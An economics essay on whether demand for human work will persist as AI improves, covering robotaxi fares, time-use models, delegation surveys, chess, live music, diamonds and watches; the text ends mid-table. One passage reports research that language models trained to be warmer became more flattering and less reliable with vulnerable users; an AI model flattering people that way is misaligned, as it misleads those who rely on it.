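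This limit applies only if the two versions serve the same purpose. A collector who wants a particular painter's work may not consider an AI print a substitute at any price. Human work can then become more expensive as machine goods get cheaper, as it did in the two-good economy. The experiments compare similar goods, so they mostly measure demand in cases where the human and AI versions serve the same purpose.

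Exclusivity also limits how many people can buy. In the last of Imas and Madarász's experiments, exclusion raised the median bid by 50%, but only 60 of the 100 people could buy. If every buyer paid the median bid, exclusion would cut revenue by 10% (0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9). Imas and Madarász calculate that excluding this many people would raise a seller's profit only if each print cost at least about $2 to make. Cheap automated production would therefore make it less attractive to exclude so many people, although excluding fewer might still raise profit.

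The experiments offer people one product at a time, so they can't show whether higher bids for human-made goods raise the human share of spending. A participant who offers $5 instead of $2.50 for a T-shirt made by a person has $2.50 less to spend on other things. The human share rises if that money would otherwise have gone to a machine-made good, but it may not change if the money would have gone to a haircut.

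Imas's forecast also depends on how the premium changes with income. These experiments did not compare premiums at different incomes or give some participants much larger budgets to see what they would buy. Even if every buyer kept paying a premium of a few cents or dollars, it would become a smaller share of their budgets as those budgets grew.

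## Taxi rides and therapy: when the machine's service is as good or better

Taxi passengers mostly want to get somewhere, while therapy patients may want another person to listen to them, so people seem more likely to pay extra for a human therapist than for a human driver. Robotaxis now compete with human drivers in several American cities, so we can observe which riders choose and how much they pay. The evidence on therapy, nursing and teaching is thinner and comes mostly from surveys.

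### What riders pay to go without a driver

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. In spring 2025, a price-comparison app collected nearly 90,000 quotes for the same routes and times in San Francisco. The average fares were $14.44 for Lyft, $15.58 for Uber and $20.43 for Waymo, according to CleanTechnica. Waymo also had the longest waits. Even so, 70% of the people who had tried Waymo preferred it to the other two, according to In Business Phoenix's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo’s Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*.

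Obi (2026), the company behind the app, then did a second study of nearly 95,000 rides in San Francisco and the South Bay from late November 2025 to 1 January 2026, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). By then Waymo cost only 12% to 27% more than its rivals, and TaxiPoint explains that Waymo had cut its fares while Uber and Lyft had raised theirs. The difference had almost disappeared on longer trips, Sherwood News reports. Average waits were 5.7 minutes for Waymo, 5.1 for Lyft and 3.2 for Uber.

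Someone who paid $20.43 for a Waymo when an Uber would have come sooner for $15.58 must have valued the driverless ride at least $4.85 more. For that rider, the Waymo's advantages outweighed any benefit of having a human driver. Those advantages may include the car, the driving style, privacy and not having to tip, so we can't tell whether the rider disliked having a driver or was just indifferent. Riders also pay extra for better rides with a driver. Premium rides grew from 14% of Uber's trips to about 20% in the two years to mid-2026, according to Gridwise, which tracks drivers' earnings.

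Part of Waymo's appeal could be novelty. The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) describes the cars as tourist attractions. Novelty should wear off, but card data in Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* show 33% of Waymo's customers returning 13 quarters after their first ride, compared with 23% for Uber and 14% for Lyft. Waymo's first customers were probably unusually keen on the technology, which would inflate its figure. YipitData notes that people who started using Waymo in late 2025 were also unusually heavy users of ride services.

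Most of these people kept using human drivers. A year after their first Waymo ride, Uber customers were spending only 7.5% less on Uber. In June 2026, Waymo took 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to YipitData estimates reported by Business Insider and cited in a Russian news report, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026). The Star reported a 27% share for San Francisco a year earlier, but Waymo has expanded its service area since then, so the two numbers don't show a decline.

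A 15% share doesn't mean that the other 85% went to people who wanted a driver, because Waymo has a limited number of cars, doesn't go everywhere and still tends to cost more. The shrinking price gap is also hard to interpret. To fill more cars, a company has to attract people who care less about going driverless, so its premium can fall even if its first customers are as enthusiastic as ever. Waymo is certainly carrying more people. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, the most in any month so far, although the cars drove nearly half their miles empty.

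Drivers' gross pay per working hour rose 7.3% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to $24.41, according to Gridwise. But *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports, using Gridwise data, that drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. How much of this decline Waymo caused is unknown, because some of its passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, driven themselves or stayed at home.

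These figures contain no evidence that many riders would pay much just to have a human driver. Riders seem to choose Uber and Lyft mainly for price, speed and coverage, all of which a larger robotaxi fleet could match.

### Why a free service can be worth nothing

In the last section, a buyer would pay the price of the machine version plus a premium for the human one, which assumes that the human version is worth at least as much. Trammell thinks that many human services will eventually be worth so much less that people would turn them down even if they were free. His Forethought essay builds on an idea the economist Gary Becker published in 1965. Everyone has about the same number of hours, and the main drawback of enjoying something is often that it takes time away from something else.

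Suppose an hour with a human language tutor is worth $40 to someone, and the best other use of that hour is free and worth $25. The tutor can charge up to $15. If machines raise the value of the alternative to $40, the tutor can charge nothing, even though the lesson is as good as before. If they raise it to $60, the tutor would have to pay the student $20 to attend.

Taxi rides work the same way, since a passenger can take only one car per trip. Trammell expects rich people who prefer Waymo would refuse a free Uber, much as most people today would refuse to commute on a free horse once the novelty wore off.

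He captures this with a change to his utility function:

u(K, L) = (1 - L) × N(1 - e^-K) + L

L is now the fraction of a person's time that goes to a human service, and the remaining 1 - L goes to machine-made goods. K is the quantity of those goods, and N is their quality. A person's utility would be 1 if they spent all their time on the human service and N(1 - e^-K) if they spent it all on machine-made goods. Each unit of time moved from the goods to the service therefore changes utility by 1 - N(1 - e^-K). Once N(1 - e^-K) is greater than 1, any time spent on the human service makes the person worse off, whatever the service's price.

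| Quality of machine-made goods (N) | Quantity (K) above which nobody wants the human service |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | No quantity is enough |
| 1.5 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.11 |

In the first row, an hour with machines never becomes as good as an hour with a person, no matter how many machines there are. In the other rows, abundance hurts workers, though it helped them in the two-good economy, where a concert didn't take time away from anything else.

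Under this formula, people spend all their time on the human service until N(1 - e^-K) reaches 1 and none afterwards, because the tenth hour of human company is worth as much as the first. It seems more realistic that the first few minutes matter most. One way to allow for that, which isn't in Trammell's essay, is to replace the final L with √L. If M = N(1 - e^-K), the best L is then 1/(4M²), as long as M is at least 0.5.

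| Value of time spent with machines (M) | Time wanted for a free human service, Trammell's formula | With √L | With √L, in a 16-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 16 hours |
| 1 | Any amount is equally good | 25% | 4 hours |
| 2 | 0% | 6% | 1 hour |
| 5 | 0% | 1% | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 0% | 0.25% | 2 minutes |

With this change, people always want some human company, but less and less of it, say ten minutes a day. They might value those minutes highly, but about as many people could provide company as wanted it, and each could offer far more than ten minutes a day. Competition would keep the price low unless customers wanted one particular person.

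### Appetite, living space and children

Trammell has other limits in mind besides time. People can eat only so much, so a meal by a human cook takes the place of a machine-made one that may be healthier and taste better. A hike with a human guide uses energy that could go to a safer and more beautiful hike. Handmade furniture takes up space that could hold something more comfortable. Machines might also loosen these limits, for example with drugs that let people sleep less, and people could spend a lot on that too.

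Living space is probably a weaker limit than time, because machines can build bigger houses wherever there is land, but nobody can buy more hours in a day.

Trammell cites a 2026 paper by Yanagimoto that uses the same reasoning to explain why people have fewer children and why subsidies do little to change that. In this account, raising a child is about as enjoyable as ever, but the other things parents could do with their time keep getting better. If this is right, it is a striking example of the time argument, since few people think a machine could replace their child. People still have children, though, so better alternatives have reduced the demand without ending it.

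The argument is weaker for services that save the buyer time. A nanny saves the parents time but takes up the child's, so the parents have to decide whether a person or a machine would make better use of the child's time. The formula also treats every hour as either human or machine, whereas a teacher can use an AI system in class.

Therapy takes up time, but most patients go to feel better during the rest of the week, not to enjoy the hour itself. Someone who is awake for 112 hours a week and spends one of them in therapy comes out ahead if it improves the other 111 by more than about 0.9%. This threshold is the same however enjoyable the other hours are, so machines that make those hours more enjoyable don't reduce the value of effective therapy. But a machine that produces the same improvement as a human therapist could displace the therapist.

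### How much help people want from AI

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The survey ran from April to July 2026 and covered nine areas of life, with five tasks in each. Each person rated one randomly chosen task per area from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it), and said what they would pay for an automated version.

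| Area | Average amount wanted from AI (0 to 4) | Median one-time payment |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 | $10 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 | $10 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | $5 |

Travel came first of the nine areas and mental health last. For mental health tasks, 32% wanted no AI at all, compared with 10% for travel. People also trusted AI least for mental health, at 2.49 on a five-point scale, and were most likely to say they would pay nothing for AI in that area (44%).

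Still, about two thirds of the respondents wanted AI to do at least a little of a mental health task, and 10% wanted it to do everything. Those who wanted some help with emotional distress mostly described support rather than a replacement, and one asked for "a sounding board". Learning came third overall, so teaching may be automated even though it involves people. But children in a classroom, unlike adults learning a skill, may need someone to keep order and notice when they are unhappy.

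The sample probably overstates acceptance among the general public, because everyone in it had used AI and 62% had a positive view of it. The bigger problem for judging demand for human workers is that people who reject AI for a task won't necessarily pay a human to do it. Someone who doesn't want AI to help with coping strategies may want to work them out alone or with a friend rather than pay a therapist. The survey also includes no tasks close to nursing, where much of the work is physical.

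### Reasons for wanting a human, and what could remove them

Suppose three patients all insist on a human doctor. One thinks doctors make fewer mistakes than machines. Another wants to hear bad news from someone who can feel sorry about it. The third would be happy with a machine, but only a licensed doctor is allowed to write the prescription. All three would give the same answer in a survey, but they would respond very differently to a better machine.

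In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) calls these reasons trust, authenticity and legal requirements. He considers trust and legal requirements temporary barriers, but thinks authenticity is rooted more deeply in human nature and may last longer.

**Trust.** The first patient should change doctors once the machine has a better record. Korinek expects this to happen gradually, as younger people grow up with AI services. Until then, he expects professionals to act as a "human veneer", passing on the AI's diagnosis because adding their own judgement would often make it worse. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who rated their trust in the AI one point higher wanted about half a point more automation of the task. Those who had already used AI for a task also wanted more automation. That fits Korinek's view, but the survey can't show that experience creates trust,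 because people who trust AI are more likely to try it.

Trust may also come slowly in therapy, where a good result is harder to recognise than a safe arrival by taxi. Making a machine more pleasant to talk to can also make it a worse therapist. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which training language models to be warmer made them less reliable and more likely to flatter, especially with vulnerable users.

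Laws can keep a person in a job that customers wouldn't pay for. Axios reported that in early 2026 Tesla's robotaxis in the San Francisco area still carried a human safety driver, and that the company needed further permits to run a fully driverless service in California. The driver was almost certainly not there because passengers had asked for one. The rides cost less than half as much as rivals' rides, probably because Tesla was subsidising them.

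Imas told Patel that licensing and the need for someone to be accountable for the work will keep people such as lawyers employed, even where clients don't care whether a human does the job. Trammell thinks all such rules are temporary, including those that require judges, jurors and legislators to be human. Political systems have changed many times, and he expects more efficient ones run by AI to outcompete the rest.

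Licensing rules could take a long time to change, since licensed professionals have every reason to defend them. But even a permanent rule may not preserve much work. If the law only requires a doctor's signature, one doctor could sign off hundreds of machine decisions a day. The profession might then shrink, even if the few people with licences earned a great deal.

A machine's better track record won't persuade a dying patient who wants another person to share their distress. The economist Daniel Susskind distinguishes between understanding what someone feels and feeling it with them. Machines have become good at the first, but the second would seem to require a machine that has feelings of its own. For this patient, sharing the distress is the whole service, so it makes no sense to call a machine without feelings a better provider.

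Korinek replies that people who choose a human therapist or nanny for the sake of authenticity will have to give up more and more quality as machines get better. A patient might accept a human therapist who takes a month longer to relieve a depression, but probably not one who takes two years longer. This is the time argument again, except that the patient gives up health. It is convincing when patients want both company and a cure, but much less so at a deathbed, where no cure is possible.

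### Comparative advantage and moral limits

Susskind asks more generally what paid work would be left if machines could do every task better than people. He finds three limits to automation: comparative advantage, preference and morality. Preference includes the desire for authenticity, as well as the pleasure of knowing that a person made or achieved something, which matters more for art and sport.

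Comparative advantage alone could give displaced taxi drivers other work, as it did for the teacher competing with robots. But Susskind accepts that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage, and in his own models wages can fall to zero as people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks. Korinek adds that horses still have a comparative advantage over people in some tasks, but this did little to preserve their economic value once engines arrived.

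One objection to the limit of preference is that tastes change, and hardly anyone wants a human no matter what they have to give up. Susskind doubts that people will always insist on a human doctor, however good the alternative becomes. He also notes that professionals often mistake the way they have always solved a problem for what the customer wants. Many people, for example, were happy to swap an accountant's personal touch for tax software.

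Moral limits concern what people think ought to happen, which can differ from what they'd choose for themselves. A defendant might prefer an AI judge that is less likely to make a mistake, yet believe that only a human should send another human to prison. Some people hold this view because they think a machine can't be responsible for a decision. Others think a judge should be someone who could be in the defendant's place.

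How well these beliefs survive depends on whether the people who hold them care about results at all. If people want a human judge partly because human courts seem fairer, a fair enough machine would remove their objection. If they care only about who decides, no improvement in the machine can remove the objection, but it could become painful to maintain. If AI courts convicted far fewer innocent people, keeping human judges would mean knowingly sending more innocent people to prison. Susskind thinks even committed believers would then start to ask whether they care about results after all.

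Korinek sees a similar role for people in deciding what AI systems should aim for, since systems that set their own standards could drift from what humans value. This may be the best reason to keep a human involved, but it doesn't clearly create many jobs. A society could insist on human judges and human control of AI while spending very little of its income on either.

### Will the taste for human company last?

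Imas thinks it is too easy to assume that people will get used to AI therapists and stop caring. He offered Patel an evolutionary argument. Some people might be happy to socialise with an AI, while others might have an almost moral aversion to it. The second group would be more likely to find partners and have children, so natural selection could strengthen the taste for human company over time. Imas called this a big question and said he wasn't making a prediction. Patel replied that it depends on how people reproduce in future.

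Even with ordinary reproduction, selection would take many generations, while machines may overtake human therapists within years. Selection would also favour wanting a human partner, which helps people have children, rather than wanting to pay a human professional, which is the preference Imas's argument needs. Someone could use an AI therapist, ride in a robotaxi and spend the time saved on dates. If machines take over most jobs, friends and relatives will also have more time for each other, and their company is free, so people might spend more time together while paying each other less.

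Trammell raised a different kind of selection, which works through wealth. Suppose two people are equally rich and tire of machine-made goods equally fast, but one also likes having a human therapist. Neither has a reason to save more than the other, so the taste for human therapists needn't die out. But a person who never tires of what machines can do, perhaps because they want to explore the universe, will save more and eventually own most of the wealth. Total spending will then mostly reflect that person's tastes, even if nearly everyone else still prefers to talk to a human.

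## Live music, sport and chess

Many taxi riders pay extra for a machine that drives better than a person, but chess fans mostly pay to watch humans. A computer beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, and chess programs are now far stronger than any human. Yet in November and December 2026, Gukesh Dommaraju of India and Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan are playing for the world title in Geneva. The International Chess Federation's regulations for the match list a prize fund of $2.5 million (FIDE, 2026).

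### Why people watch the weaker players

The 2021 World Chess Championship match peaked at 613,000 simultaneous viewers, according to Play Magnus Group's *Record Viewership for Chess as Magnus Carlsen Wins FIDE World Championship* (2021). In 2025, a year without a title match, the most-watched chess event was the Esports World Cup. It peaked at just under 260,000 viewers and paid $1.5 million to 16 players, according to Nuh and Grez's *‘Undoubtedly the GOAT’* (2026).

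Chess engines have their own competitions. In a 100-game final that ended in April 2026, Stockfish beat a newcomer called Reckless by 59 points to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. In 2017 the organisers said, with figures published by Chessdom, that their audience rivalled those of the top human invitational tournaments, but they relied on web statistics and warned that nobody can measure an online audience precisely. An older computer championship ran from 1974 to 2024. Its hosts described it in ECAI's *The 50th Anniversary World Computer Chess Championships* (2024) as a long experiment that had succeeded in spurring AI research. Trammell accepts in his Forethought essay that people spend more in total watching humans play chess than watching bots.

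The rules against cheating in chess suggest that spectators pay to see what a person can work out under pressure. Players in Geneva go through a security check, may not bring a phone, and may leave the venue during a game only with an arbiter. A hidden engine would improve the moves but ruin the match for spectators. Cycling bans hidden motors for the same reason. In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), the podcaster Cardiff Garcia imagines a machine that sinks 90% of its basketball shots from 60 feet, and says he would still prefer to watch human players.

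Spectators also care who is playing. In 2024 more than 250,000 people watched the streamer IShowSpeed play chess against the boxer Manny Pacquiao, according to Dexerto's *Hikaru & GothamChess stunned as IShowSpeed vs Pacquiao breaks chess stream record* (2024). Neither man is a professional chess player, but their game drew about as many viewers as the Esports World Cup did at its peak.

Better AI has also made human chess easier to follow. The Geneva broadcast combines grandmaster commentary with AI predictions of the next move and estimates of each player's winning chances, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026). These estimates let viewers who can't judge a position themselves see when a player has made a serious mistake.

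Chess is the best evidence that some demand for human performers will survive any improvement in machines. The evidence is imperfect because programmers built chess engines to win, not to entertain. A machine with a personality and deliberate weaknesses might attract more fans. But Trammell finds it conceivable that even a quintillion-dollar effort would fail to produce entertainment that people prefer to Lionel Messi or Magnus Carlsen.

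Even if fans always prefer human chess to engine chess, they could still spend a shrinking share of their income on chess as new entertainments compete for their time.

### The string quartet and the cinema orchestra

Live performance was the original example of the Baumol effect. In *Performing Arts*, Baumol and Bowen (1966) traced the cost pressures on American theatre, opera, music and dance to their technology. Output per working hour across the economy had risen by about 2% a year for half a century, but live performance left little room to save labour. Time magazine gave the example of Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14, which takes four musicians 40 minutes to play, as it did in 1826.

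If the musicians' pay rises by 2% a year along with everyone else's, after 50 years a performance costs about 2.7 times as much relative to goods that take less and less labour to make. Audiences, donors or governments have to cover the difference. Performing companies have mostly avoided ever-growing deficits by adjusting their productions, increasing demand and raising more money from donors and grants.

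But musicians earn more from the rising cost of live music only if someone keeps paying for it, and cinema owners stopped. Silent films needed live music, and by 1926 American cinemas employed about 22,000 musicians, a fifth of the national musicians' union's members, according to Local 802 AFM's *Musicians vs the talkies*. *The Jazz Singer*, the first full-length film with synchronised singing and speech, opened in 1927. *The Birth of the Talkies* cites a government estimate that 9,885 cinema musicians, about half of them all, lost their jobs in the two years when sound film spread fastest.

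The union fought back with advertisements in some 600 newspapers. Time's *Weber v. Robots* describes the advertisements' drawing, in which a robot brutally plucks a harp while a muse weeps and a dog howls. The campaign did not persuade the public. Cinema-goers had come for the film, and the orchestra only accompanied it.

Cinema audiences also didn't have to give up human music, because people had played the soundtrack too. But one recording served every cinema in the country. A taste for human performers therefore protects most performers only if each audience wants its own.

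### Player pianos and 200,000 musicians

The economist Adam Ozimek is more optimistic. In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, he starts with the player piano, which Edwin Votey invented in 1895. It played music encoded as holes in a roll of paper, and a person only had to pump the pedals. The player piano has almost disappeared, but hotels and restaurants still hire pianists. Ozimek concludes that many jobs survive long after machines could do them because customers want what he calls the human touch.

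The player piano's failure is weak evidence, because it also competed with the phonograph and later with radio. Ozimek recognises that recordings have been the greater threat to live musicians. He points out that people can hear the best concerts in history almost for free, yet bars in almost every American town still pay bands to play, even terrible ones. More than 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since at least 1850.

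However, a reader commented below the essay that the population had grown more than four and a half times since 1900, while the number of musicians had grown only about two and a half times. So there are only a little more than half as many musicians per person as in 1900, although Americans are far richer. The count probably misses many people who play for money at weekends but have another main job. Even so, it gives no reason to expect a growing fraction of workers to perform for a living as a society gets richer.

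Ozimek also cites restaurants. Diners at some American chains have been able to order and pay on a tablet since 2013, but the country still has 1.9 million waiters, and official forecasters expect that number to fall by only 1% over the next decade. He treats the job as one that could, in theory, be fully automated. But a tablet can't carry plates or clear a table, so restaurants may keep waiters for those tasks rather than because diners enjoy their company. His stronger evidence is that expensive restaurants use fewer tablets and more staff, even though their customers could most easily afford the technology.

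He conjectures that the human touch is a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as their incomes rise, but says that evidence is hard to come by. If he is right, some human jobs would stay in demand, but their share of spending could still fall. Most food is a normal good too, and its share of spending falls as incomes rise. For human performance to take a rising share, it has to be a luxury good.

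### How large could the sector become?

The arts, entertainment and recreation sector accounts for 1.1% of US GDP, with less than 0.6% in wages. Live performance is only part of the sector, which also includes casinos, golf courses and gyms. However, the sector excludes films and recorded music, and the wage figure excludes what self-employed performers earn.

If wages stayed at about half of the sector's output, the sector would have to grow to more than a third of GDP before those wages made up 20% of GDP. That is possible in theory. Hubmer estimates the sector's income elasticity at almost two, so each doubling of income would nearly double the sector's share of spending. After five doublings, or a 32-fold rise in income, the share would be around a third.

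History gives little support for extending the trend that far. American incomes have doubled roughly three times since 1900, but Trammell notes that neither live music nor entertainment as a whole has appreciably increased its share of spending. Like the Mongolians in his example, Americans found other things to buy as they got richer.

Technology has also let people enjoy far more performances without hiring more performers. A film, for example, needs its actors only once, however many people watch it. Trammell observes that people spend much more in total on films than on live theatre, although a theatre ticket often costs more.

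### One singer for a thousand towns

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 why this can make a few performers very rich. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* summarises his two reasons. First, lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent. As Rosen put it, hearing several mediocre singers "does not add up to a single outstanding performance." Second, some technologies let one performer serve the whole market at once. With the phonograph, people who might never have heard anyone better than their town's best singer could listen to Enrico Caruso.

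Suppose there are 1,000 towns with 10,000 listeners each, and every listener spends $10 a year on singing. When singers have to appear in person, the best singer in each town earns $100,000. Once recordings arrive, everyone spends their $10 on the best singer in the country, who earns $100 million. Singers as a group still receive the same share of national income, but 999 of them no longer earn a living from singing.

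The winner doesn't need to be much better than the rest. If recordings cost the same, listeners have no reason to choose the second-best singer unless their tastes differ. Tastes do differ, so markets support many stars, but far fewer than one per town.

Felix Koenig found this pattern in the spread of television across the United States in the mid-twentieth century. Television raised the pay of top entertainers at the expense of those at the bottom, according to the American Economic Association.

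Ozimek points out that film studios keep hiring the same stars although countless unknown actors want the roles. Since other actors can't replace these stars, he doubts that digital copies could. He may be right, but that doesn't help the unknown actors, because the more attached audiences are to one person, the less they want to see anyone else.

Professional chess is similarly unequal. Two players will share the $2.5 million prize fund for the world title in Geneva, while the nine officials whose stipends appear in the regulations will share €38,300. Chess.com, the largest chess website, has more than 250 million members, so the prize fund comes to about one cent per member. Prizes are much smaller below the title match. The 2025 FIDE World Cup divided $2 million among 206 players, an average of less than $10,000 each.

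Even at the top, much of the money goes to people and firms other than the performers. In its call for bids to host the match, FIDE (2026) estimated a total budget of $8.5 million. The minimum prize fund is about 29% of that, and FIDE's fee is another 13%. So even if human entertainment took a large share of spending, typical performers might not earn much, and performers as a group might not receive most of the money.

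### Bar bands, choirs and chess clubs

Much live performance doesn't scale like this. Rosen noted that people would rather hear a concert in a moderate-sized hall than in a baseball stadium, so a live performer can't keep adding listeners without making the experience worse for the others. Someone who wants to dance near the band, or hear a friend play, needs musicians in the room.

Dempster (2012), in *The Wolf Report and Baumol's Curse*, objects to economic studies that treat the 55 largest American orchestras as the whole field. These orchestras dominate the field's finances but give only about a third of the country's professional orchestral concerts. When amateur orchestras are included, orchestras outside this group give the great majority of concerts.

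The number of jobs depends heavily on audience size. Suppose 250 million Americans each went to hear a four-person band once a week, and each musician played four nights a week.

| Audience at each performance | Performances a week | Musicians needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (a bar) | 5 million | 5 million |
| 1,000 (a concert hall) | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 50,000 (a stadium) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 250 million (a broadcast) | 1 | 4 |

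If everyone went to bars with live music, the United States would need about 25 times as many musicians as it has now, but they would still be only about 3% of its workers. If half the ticket money went to the band, a ticket would have to cost about $46 for each musician to earn $60,000 a year. Total spending on tickets would be $600 billion, roughly 2% of GDP.

These numbers use today's incomes. In an economy ten times as rich, musicians would keep the same share of income only if people paid ten times as much for the same evening or went out more often. Time severely limits the second option, because few people want to hear a band every night. People could also choose smaller audiences, and the very rich might hire a band for themselves. Local performance can spread money among many more people than stadium tours do, but a weekly night out for everyone falls far short of supporting a whole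 workforce.

Many people also perform for pleasure. Most Chess.com members will never win a prize but play each other anyway. People in choirs and amateur football teams want human company at least as much as concert audiences do, but nobody has to pay them to take part. If machines took over most jobs, people would have more time for these activities, and more of them would be willing to play music in bars for free. This would mean more live music but lower pay for professional musicians, unless listeners insisted on particular performers.

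Amateurs do pay for lessons, and one-to-one teaching needs much more labour per customer than a concert. If one in ten of those 250 million people took a weekly music lesson, and each teacher gave 25 lessons a week, they would need a million teachers. But pupils may insist less firmly on a human teacher than audiences do on a human soloist. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, learning was one of the areas where people wanted the most help from AI.

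## Diamonds and mechanical watches: what happens to originals when copies are cheap

Someone who buys a spoon or a ring usually can't see who or what made it, whereas a chess fan can see who is playing. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen compared a hand-wrought silver spoon, worth ten to twenty dollars, with a machine-made one that is just as useful. Even an aluminium spoon costing ten to twenty cents may be as useful. The owner of the hand-wrought spoon will say that it is more beautiful. But if the owner learned that it was really a machine-made imitation, so good that only a trained eye could spot it, Veblen reckoned that their enjoyment of the spoon, including its beauty, would drop by 80 or 90% or more.

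He concluded that much of what people enjoy as beauty is costliness. His percentage was a guess, but diamonds and watches now provide a rough test of the idea. In both markets, technology has produced a cheap substitute that is as good as the original or better.

### The natural diamond lost its price but kept a premium

A laboratory-grown diamond is chemically the same as a mined one, but it forms in weeks instead of up to billions of years. Experts say nobody can tell the two apart with the naked eye (Lee 2026, *Welcome to the Era of Lab-Grown Diamonds*). In a survey of 10,474 American couples who married in 2025, 61% had chosen a laboratory-grown stone for the engagement ring, up from 52% a year earlier. The survey's reported growth since 2020 implies a share of about 18% in that year.

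The table shows prices for a one-carat stone. The 2017 and 2018 figures come from *Lab-created diamond prices on the wane* (Zimnisky, 2018). The others come from a Wall Street Journal report, as summarised by KFGO, and the 2016 figures are calculated from its percentages.

| | Lab-grown | Natural | Difference | Natural price as a multiple of lab-grown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $5,320 | $6,540 | $1,220 | 1.2 |
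| March 2017 | $4,850 | $5,850 | $1,000 | 1.2 |
| March 2018 | $4,350 | $6,150 | $1,800 | 1.4 |
| Mid-2020s | $745 | $3,925 | $3,180 | 5.3 |

The price of the natural stone fell by 40%, but its premium over the copy more than doubled in dollars. The diamond analyst Paul Zimnisky told S&P Global Market Intelligence (2021) that he expected natural stones to hold a premium. He was right, but the premium did not protect owners from the fall in price.

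If the premium had stayed at its 2016 level, a natural stone would now cost about $2,000. It costs nearly twice that, for at least two possible reasons. Buyers who don't care about origin have switched to grown stones, so those still buying natural stones may care most about it. Or grown stones may have become so cheap that they no longer impress anyone, as Veblen would have expected. We can't tell from prices alone which matters more.

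Natural stones also became cheaper for reasons other than competition from laboratories. Diamond World's *Natural Diamond Prices Fall 51% as Festive Buying Supports Stabilization* (2026) puts the average one-carat stone at $8,007 in 2021 and $3,898 in 2026, but 2021 was an unusually good year for luxury goods. Fortune (2025) also mentions inflation, weaker Chinese demand and fewer marriage proposals after the pandemic. Still, the pattern of the decline suggests that the copies mattered a good deal. Fortune (2023) reported that prices fell much more sharply for the rough stones used in one- and two-carat solitaire rings, where lab-grown diamonds had made the most progress, than for the rest of the market. Zimnisky told Richardson, in *Diamond prices collapse as labs overtake mined stones and upend luxury market*, that some high-quality stones of two carats or more, in shapes such as oval and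 marquise, had even gained value.

Couples have used only part of the savings to buy bigger stones. The average price of an engagement ring fell from $5,200 in 2024 to $4,600 in 2025, while the average stone grew from 1.7 to 1.9 carats, according to Rapaport's *Lab-Grown ‘Taking Over’ Engagement-Ring Spending* (2026). Rings with lab-grown stones cost $4,300 on average and accounted for about 57% of spending on engagement rings.

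Little of that $4,300 now pays for the diamond. In early 2026 a high-grade three-carat lab-grown stone sold for $126 a carat wholesale, or under $400 in total, according to JCK's *Lab-Grown Diamond Wholesale Prices Are in Freefall; Retail Margins May Be Next* (2026). The rest goes to the metal, the setting and the jeweller. One New York dealer showed JCK a pair of frog-shaped earrings covered in natural stones and said it wouldn't matter if the stones were lab-grown, because customers were paying for the designer's effort. He has a financial interest in saying so, but his point is plausible. When a material becomes cheap, spending can move to the work people do with it, or to the shop's profit.

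### What De Beers did

De Beers, the mining company that once had a near-monopoly on diamonds, first tried to make lab-grown stones look cheap. In 2018 it launched its own lab-grown brand, Lightbox, at a flat $800 a carat, far below the going rate. In 2025 it announced that it would close the brand. A year later Duncan Wanblad, chief executive of its parent company Anglo American, admitted that De Beers had underestimated lab-grown stones, according to IDEX's *“We Underestimated Lab Grown Threat,” says Anglo CEO*. The company had expected a quick recovery, as in earlier slumps.

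In July 2026 De Beers cut its official prices to bring them closer to market prices and dropped 25 of its regular buyers (Canadian Mining Journal, *De Beers cuts diamond prices, axes 25 elite buyers*, 2026). In the following quarter it sold 71% more carats than a year earlier, but revenue rose only 4% (Diamond World, *De Beers’ Rough Diamond Sales Volume Rises 71% in Q3 2026*, 2026). Revenue per carat therefore fell by roughly 40%.

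Anglo American has been trying to sell its 85% stake in De Beers since 2024. By July 2026 it was discussing a price of about $1 billion, less than half the value it had put on the business in February, according to Bloomberg's *Anglo said to be in talks to sell De Beers* (2026). In November, Botswana, where De Beers has its largest mines, said it would double its stake to 30% as part of a sale to a group of investors. Motseta (2026) reports in *Diamond-rich Botswana says it will increase its stake in De Beers* that the deal is not final.

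De Beers' chief executive said in September that prices had begun to rise because old mines were closing and demand was growing (IDEX's *Are Diamond Prices Really Rising?*). But in November sellers lowered about twice as many asking prices as they raised, according to IDEX. Zimnisky expects natural stones to recover once lab-grown ones are cheap enough to count as costume jewellery. He points out that manufactured rubies and sapphires have long existed without destroying the market for natural ones. That precedent is reasonable, but it doesn't show how low diamond prices will go before they recover.

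### How mechanical watches came back

A mechanical watch runs on a spring and gears. In December 1969 the Japanese company Seiko began selling the first quartz wristwatch, which keeps time by counting the vibrations of a crystal. It was accurate to about five seconds a month, while a very good mechanical watch can be off by that much in a day. The first model cost about as much as a small car, but quartz watches soon became far cheaper than mechanical ones.

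Switzerland had dominated the world market with mechanical watches, and the new technology nearly destroyed its industry. The approximate figures below come from the Swiss industry's own statistics.

| | Before the crisis, 1970s | Low point, 1980s | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 90,000 | just over 30,000 | 65,000 |
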